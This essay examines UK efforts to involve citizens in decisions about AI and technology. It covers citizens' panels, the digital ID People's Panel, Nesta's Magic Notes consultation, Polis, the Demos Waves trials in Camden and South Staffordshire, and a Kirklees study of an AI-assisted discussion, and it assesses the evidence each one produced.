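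Some people in Westminster have argued, to Levin and colleagues or elsewhere, that the House of Commons is already an assembly of citizens chosen to represent the public. The co-authors answer that politicians would keep the final decision. That addresses the fear that panels would become a rival parliament, but not the suspicion that they are redundant. A better answer is that an election gives each voter one choice covering everything from tax to defence, so it reveals little about how people would balance privacy against accuracy in one computer system. MPs also meet constituents, but they hear most from those who get in touch.

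Accountability is a harder problem. One former minister said that after devolution, the public went on blaming ministers for decisions they no longer controlled. A former official had the opposite worry, that people in government would use public participation to avoid their own responsibilities. The co-authors' reply meets both concerns in principle, because a minister who can refuse a panel's advice keeps control of the decision. But refusing may be difficult in practice, and the co-authors themselves warn that ignoring a panel would damage trust further. The more influence a panel has, the easier it is for ministers to blame it when things go wrong. Requiring ministers to publish their own reasons for accepting advice, as well as for rejecting it, would make that harder.

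Another former minister doubted that ordinary people would get past easy answers, and predicted that a panel on education would call for more funding and better discipline without getting into the detail of how schools teach reading. Climate Assembly UK is a reasonable counterexample. Its 108 members met over six weekends in 2020 and recommended measures that would cost some of them money, including higher prices for people who fly often or far.

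That success leads to a subtler objection. People who have spent six weekends studying a subject no longer think like the rest of the public, so they stop being a representative sample. This is true, but it doesn't stop a panel from doing its job, because a panel is supposed to show what a similar group would think after hearing the evidence, not what people think now, as a poll does. But a minister can't treat the panel's approval as proof that everyone else will accept the policy.

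Ireland's assembly on abortion is an encouraging case. 64 per cent of its members backed abortion without restrictions, and 66.4 per cent of voters later chose to repeal the constitutional ban. But the members and voters were answering different questions, and the referendum came after a long national debate. A minister introducing an AI tool will seldom have a referendum or a long debate, so it is worth following the co-authors' suggestion to poll the public on a panel's recommendations.

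### Consultation after the decision

Panels may also lend approval to decisions that government has already made. Levin met this suspicion when she ran a weekend panel of 30 people on migration for workers. The panel's principles were to guide a committee's scrutiny of government policy, but one participant, George, began by calling the panel a "tick-box exercise".

The closest the government has come to the White Paper's model, a panel on digital ID, shows why people think so. Starmer announced a digital ID scheme in September 2025, and nearly three million people signed a petition against it. In January 2026 the government dropped its plan to make the ID compulsory for right-to-work checks, and in March it opened a consultation, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government opens consultation on digital ID scheme* (2026). It convened the panel only after the consultation had opened.

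The UK government's *People's Panel on Digital ID* describes a panel of up to 120 people, chosen by lottery, who attend seven workshops run by the research company Ipsos. An oversight group that included civil liberties experts and MPs gave advice about balance. This is close to what Curtis and her co-authors recommend, although according to Westminster Brief's *Digital ID*, the minister presented the panel to Parliament as building on the earlier net zero assembly.

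The government made a weaker commitment, promising only that the recommendations would "help shape the next steps". The UK government's *Oversight Group for People's Panel on Digital ID Terms of Reference* says the panel's purpose was to influence "design choices and policy proposals", which suggests that whether to have a scheme at all was not the main question. The panel was due to finish on 21 June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Proof of Identity* (2026). SC Media UK's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* reported that the new government scrapped the scheme the next month. Because the reversal came with a change of prime minister, it is poor evidence of whether the panel had any influence.

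The episode also makes the White Paper's view that technology is a low-risk topic look dated. Digital ID is not an AI system, but it raises similar questions about personal data and state power.

### Nesta's consultation on Magic Notes

A consultation on an actual AI tool had the same problem of timing. Magic Notes, made by the British company Beam, records and transcribes social workers' meetings and drafts a summary for the social worker to check. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports what 137 people thought of it in September and October 2025. They were a group of 101 who broadly reflected the UK public and 36 people who were receiving social care.

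Nesta divided the 101 participants into 18 small groups, half of which met online. In sessions of about three and a half hours, they watched short videos about AI and the tool, discussed its benefits, risks and possible safeguards, and answered poll questions. Afterwards, 74 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and 11 per cent disagreed. When participants chose up to three safeguards that mattered most to them, 89 per cent picked human oversight.

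Nesta asked about benefits and risks only after the discussion, so the 74 per cent figure shows participants' final views but not how much they had changed. It asked both before and after whether they trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly, and the share who did rose from 46 to 58 per cent. There was no control group, so the rise could reflect the discussion, the videos or a wish to be polite to the hosts. Nobody measured whether opinion changed among people who didn't take part.

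The information was also less independent than the White Paper's rules would require. An independent expert assessed the tool, but relied mostly on Beam's own technical tests and the results that councils reported from their pilots. Beam also reviewed the video scripts. Participants gave weight to the pilot results, in which 93 per cent of social workers valued the tool and wanted to keep it.

Evidence from outside the workshops supports their insistence on human checking. Jed Meers of York Law School randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios: a social worker taking notes by hand, Magic Notes with a human check, or Magic Notes without one. Carers were fairly happy with the tool if somebody checked its summary, but strongly disliked it if nobody did.

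More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when Nesta asked the public about it, and several groups said the discussion should have come before the pilots. Beam has since said in its publicity that 83 per cent felt positive after workshops with 137 people, but that figure covers only the general public. Among people receiving social care it was 75 per cent.

Late consultation still had some effect. Beam welcomed all of Nesta's recommendations and said it was developing extra training for social workers. Nesta also made the public's approval conditional, so Beam would need a new assessment if Magic Notes began to recommend who should receive care. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI social readiness*, the developers of Consult, a government tool for analysing consultation responses, accepted every recommendation from an earlier exercise and agreed, for instance, to test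 alternatives to the OpenAI model they were using. Participants could improve both tools, but Nesta's groups had no chance to stop Magic Notes before councils began to use it.

The White Paper's poll suggests that such exercises may reassure people who only hear about them. Levin and colleagues described an imaginary government decision to respondents, telling some that a citizens' assembly had informed it and others that the public had played no part. Of those told about the assembly, 44 per cent said they would trust the government to act in people's best interests, compared with 35 per cent of the other group. However, the government in the scenario was fictional, and many respondents doubted that a real one would listen.

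## Can AI itself help more citizens take part in decisions?

In her 2023 Guardian article, Curtis hoped AI could strengthen participation, and Demos has since tested the idea with two councils. The results so far are modest. Software has helped many people contribute briefly, but it hasn't replaced the staff who make long discussions work.

### Why deliberation is expensive

Levin writes in *Democracy, tech, people and power* that only 23 per cent of people feel they have a say over decisions that affect their local area, while 50 per cent want one. She argues that councils rarely hold citizens' assemblies because each one costs hundreds of thousands of pounds and takes a lot of staff time.

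Organisers have to recruit and pay the members, and they also need a trained facilitator in each small discussion to keep it moving and draw out quiet people. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a blog post by one of its facilitators, points out that an online platform can host almost any number of small groups, but a council can't afford a facilitator for each. If 1,000 residents talked in groups of eight, the council would need 125 facilitators.

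Members also need hours to learn about a subject and listen to each other. A less demanding approach is to skip the discussion and ask far more people for a few minutes each.

### How Polis works

Polis, the tool Curtis praised in 2023, takes this cheaper approach. It uses statistics and machine learning to analyse what large groups think in their own words, according to mySociety's *Q&A for 'Tech for deliberation and participation' TICTeC 2025 session* (2025). It works like this:

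1. Organisers write a short introduction and a few opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
3. They can also write a short statement of their own. If a moderator approves it, other people vote on it too.
4. The software compares everyone's votes and groups together people who vote alike.
5. Participants see a map of the groups, the views that set each group apart and the statements that most people support.

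Nobody can reply to a statement or see who wrote it, which leaves little room for abuse.

The grouping shows whether a proposal has support from people who otherwise disagree, which an ordinary poll can miss. Suppose 800 people like a council's new chatbot and 200 dislike it. A proposal to close the phone line gets 750 votes, all from people who like the chatbot. A proposal to let callers always reach a person also gets 750 votes, but from three-quarters of each group. Both proposals have 75 per cent support overall, but only the second has support from both groups.

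In June 2020, before Curtis joined, Demos and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, used Polis to study attitudes to data-driven political campaigning. *Polis & the Political Process* (Smith, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first use of Polis with a nationally representative sample. Over a week, 997 people cast 33,714 votes. The software found a group who wanted stricter rules (38 per cent), a group who distrusted both politicians and regulators (35 per cent) and a smaller, younger group who were often unsure (18 per cent), but could not place the rest. The main finding was that all three groups wanted someone to check politicians' claims. Overall, 90 per cent agreed that campaign facts need verifying and that politicians should answer for them.

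That figure probably overstates the agreement, because people tend to agree with statements they are shown. Wording also affected the responses. In the same project, 56 per cent wanted less "red tape" stopping politicians from saying and doing what their voters want, but only 32 per cent wanted less regulation to make campaigning more efficient.

The two researchers who acted as moderators also had a lot of power, because they decided which statements participants could vote on. Participants submitted 659 statements, more than half of them gibberish or irrelevant, and the moderators accepted 35. Working-class participants wrote about as many usable statements as middle-class ones, but the moderators accepted only about half as many from them (1.9 per 100 participants, against 3.6).

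### The Waves trial

In 2025 Demos launched Waves, which tries to combine this kind of scale with real discussion. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the €1 million project, worth about £850,000 according to Fitzrovia News' *Camden Council wants to use AI to help shape decisions on adult social care* (2025). The project also aims to strengthen trust in local government, according to mySociety (2025).

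Demos leads the project and chose the technology. New Local, a think tank that works with councils, collects the lessons and shares them with other authorities. The technology companies are Remesh, PSi and CASM Technology. Camden went first, with a consultation on adult social care, and South Staffordshire followed.

Carl Miller, the project's co-director, describes the method in *Digital Democracy* as "bridge-based ranking", which favours statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. The table compares the plans for each tool with what happened, according to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026).

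| Tool | What the AI was for | What happened in Camden |
|---|---|---|
| Remesh, an online survey where people vote on each other's answers | Predicting how people would vote on answers they hadn't seen, to find points of agreement | The council didn't use the predictions, because of unresolved technical questions |
| PSi, a platform for audio discussion and voting | Helping small groups run themselves and analysing what they said | It still needed some human facilitation, and staff had to check its analysis |
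| KnowMore, CASM's new research tool | Answering participants' questions from a fixed set of trusted documents | Hardly anyone used it |

At the launch, Camden Council (2025) said it would use "the power of AI" to give thousands of residents a say. By the final phase, the panel was meeting only on Zoom.

### Four phases in Camden

In the first phase, from 22 September to 26 October 2025, over 1,200 residents answered one question about what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. They spent an average of 11 minutes on the survey and submitted 2,235 priorities, which the project team grouped into ten themes. About 59 per cent had never taken part in a council decision before. Only 29 per cent were men, although men were among the groups the council had made a special effort to reach.

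Nearly 800 of these residents offered to do more. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, selected 50 of them to reflect Camden's population, and 41 took part. Levin had originally planned a panel of 100.

The panel met online three times in November and December. After hearing from experts, members ranked "choice and control" as the most important theme, followed by affordable and fairly funded care. They then suggested 142 actions, which staff condensed to 71. Members ranked these on PSi, which gave each small group only some of the ideas, in ten-minute rounds, and quickly eliminated the least popular. Camden Council concluded that the ranking exercise "lacked sufficient rigor".

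In January and February 2026 the council took a summary back to the wider public, with a survey asking what the panel should consider next. Of the 1,123 people who started the survey, 564 finished it. Local charities and community groups also commented, and thought the conversation had paid too little attention to prevention and early support.

Thirty panel members returned for the last phase, which ran for 12 hours over three sessions in February and March. They wrote down what they expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. These expectations included fair pay for care workers, clearer information about care, and a role for residents in choosing and reviewing care providers. The panel had decided that 73 per cent support would count as consensus, and each of the five sets of expectations received between 83 and 97 per cent, or 25 to 29 people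 if everyone voted.

Camden Council's report on the findings, *We Care* (2026), states that some groups ran out of time to settle their disagreements. The top-ranked action from the second phase, bringing more care in-house, is not among the final headings. Members may have changed their minds after learning more, or the new task may have steered them away from it.

### Can a discussion run itself?

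The second phase tested whether small groups could manage without a facilitator. Trained facilitators led some discussions, while in others participants ran the conversation themselves and the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Some of these self-run groups began in silence, but Demos found that they improved with practice. Across the sessions, 83 to 93 per cent of participants felt able to share their opinions and ideas in the self-facilitated discussions.

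Quieter people still struggled. One participant said that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several people found the discussions too long, though they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. Some would also have liked to see each other, but PSi was audio-only.

The high scores are consistent with some people staying silent, because a nervous person can agree that they had a chance to speak even if they didn't take it. Speaking times would be a better measure, and software that nudges silent people must already keep some record of who has spoken.

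In January 2026 Demos answered "Yes it can" when asking whether AI can help scale deliberation, but wrote that the "jury's still out" on doing without facilitators. Camden's results don't yet support the claim about scale. The council judged PSi "not fit for our purpose", and in any case a discussion among 41 people is smaller than an ordinary citizens' assembly. Waves reached over a thousand people only through a survey.

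### What the council did next

On 6 July 2026 officials presented the results to Camden's cabinet in a report also titled *We Care* (2026). They asked councillors to note the panel's expectations and support a plan to publicise them, but did not seek a formal decision on care services. The council planned to use the findings to help shape a new social care strategy, due for approval in 2027, and to improve information and advice. It also planned to send the findings to Baroness Casey's national commission on social care and to tell participants in the autumn what had happened as a result.

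Most of the 71 ideas were things the council already did. Officials saw this as a reason to communicate better, which is fair, but the overlap also suggests that the panel needed more information before it started proposing actions.

The trial doesn't show whether Waves is cheaper than an assembly. Camden's £31,500 delivery budget excluded evaluation and the cost of Camden and Demos staff, who did much of the work. Reaching people also took a lot of work. The council advertised on bus shelters, emailed tenants, worked through community groups and offered a £1,000 prize draw. It concluded that technology "on its own does not guarantee scale", and it still prefers in-person discussions or a mix of in-person and online.

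In the final evaluation, 97 per cent of the panel said they had enough information and 93 per cent thought the outcome fairly reflected the discussion. But the panel members had volunteered twice, first for the survey and then for the panel, and 11 of the original 41 had left by the end. A lottery among volunteers can match the borough's mix of ages and ethnic groups, but it can't represent people who would never volunteer.

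The council and Demos were also assessing their own project and had good reason to want the tools to work, so their criticism of the tools is more convincing than their praise.

There is even less evidence on trust. Before the trial, New Local's *Co-designing Waves* (2025) asked whether people who deliberated would trust the outcome more. Camden's process report gives no before-and-after measure of trust. Officials told the cabinet that participants had more confidence in the council and the community to act on their ideas than in the other groups involved, and took this as a sign of existing trust. The comparison doesn't show whether Waves increased that trust, or whether anyone outside the panel felt differently.

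### South Staffordshire's local plan

The second trial could have clearer consequences, because it will inform a local plan that determines where the district builds. But residents can't decide the biggest question, which is how many homes to plan for. South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire* says national policy requires the district to plan for around 12,000 new homes by 2045. That leaves people to discuss where the homes go and what else the area needs.

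The partners seem to have changed at least one tool. The invitation in Wheaton Aston Parish Council's *Planning tomorrow, together* linked to Comhairle, a different platform from the one Camden used for its survey. A smaller representative group was due to meet between May and July 2026. South Staffordshire Council had planned to return to the wider public with a survey on 13 July, but didn't open it until 20 August. It scheduled the group's final discussions for early October, and its project page has no results yet.

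The council must also hold the consultations that planning law requires, and it ran the first over the summer. It will therefore be hard to tell which changes to the plan came from Waves unless the council records the source of each.

### An AI assistant in Kirklees

Researchers at the University of Leeds tested a different use of AI, as a source of information during a discussion. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) compares two groups from Ravensthorpe, in Kirklees, Yorkshire, that each spent three hours developing local climate proposals in April 2026. One group, of 15 people, had an AI assistant that drew its answers from selected scientific and policy documents, while the other, of 14, had no assistant.

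Two council climate officers and a researcher scored the proposals from 0 to 10 without knowing which group had written them. All three scored the AI group's proposals higher, by 31, 34 and 45 per cent, and the study's headline figure is the average, about 37 per cent. The gap was almost the same each time, at 1.6 to 1.7 points. The researcher's percentage is higher mainly because the researcher gave the other group lower marks.

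Both groups produced some proposals that scored 7, 8 or 9. The main difference was that the AI group produced hardly any very weak ones. It also produced fewer proposals overall (18, against 24), because consulting the assistant slowed the discussion. A council looking for a few good ideas might therefore gain less than one would expect from the 37 per cent figure.

The study is also very small. Its statistical tests count each proposal as separate evidence, but all the proposals came from just two groups, which may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with AI. The report does not say that the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. The group without AI also went first, so the charity running the sessions had more practice by the time it worked with the AI group. A stronger test would use many groups and vary the order.

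Even so, the comparison with Camden is useful because KnowMore and the Kirklees assistant did much the same job. Camden's participants had to decide to use KnowMore and work out how, and few did. In Kirklees, a human facilitator at each table typed in people's questions and read out the answers. These facilitators helped make the assistant useful, although Waves hoped to need fewer of them. Spaiser and colleagues conclude that AI does not remove the need for facilitators.

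They also warn that an assistant may make people less confident in what they know from experience. Some members of the AI group rated their own knowledge of climate change lower at the end than at the start. Yet residents' own knowledge was sometimes better than the assistant's answers. One answer described Ravensthorpe as a suburb, then a rural area and then a village.

### Would people who distrust AI accept the result?

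Using AI to rebuild trust can be circular. Many people in Nesta's survey leaned towards keeping AI out of the public sector. If they avoid a consultation because it uses AI, the remaining participants will be unusually comfortable with the technology, and their good reviews will hide the problem. People who stayed away may also be less willing to accept the result.

Demos and its partners have partly answered this. Camden held two workshops in July 2025 where residents tested ideas for using AI in consultations and suggested conditions for its use. They worried about accuracy, legitimacy and environmental costs, but supported a trial. Demos set up an AI ethics board to oversee the technology, and New Local argues that technology should support human contact, not replace it. These precautions are sensible, but the workshops reached only people willing to attend an event about AI, and Demos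 assembled the board that oversaw its own project.

Google's funding may put off residents who share Tinline's concern about the power of technology companies. Camden Council says the grant did not require the partners to use Google's technology and that the Camden trial used none.

A stronger reply would be to reduce how much people need to trust the AI. Organisers could publish the anonymous statements and votes so that outsiders could check how the software had grouped them. They could also leave the final decisions to people, and Camden's panel wrote and voted on its own expectations. To find out whether the AI label itself does harm, researchers could describe the same consultation to two random groups, mention AI to only one, and compare how far each accepts the result.

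Organisers could also let people take part on paper or in person. Camden offered devices and help in libraries and community centres, but everyone still had to take part online. This support helped residents who had no computer, but not those who objected to the technology.
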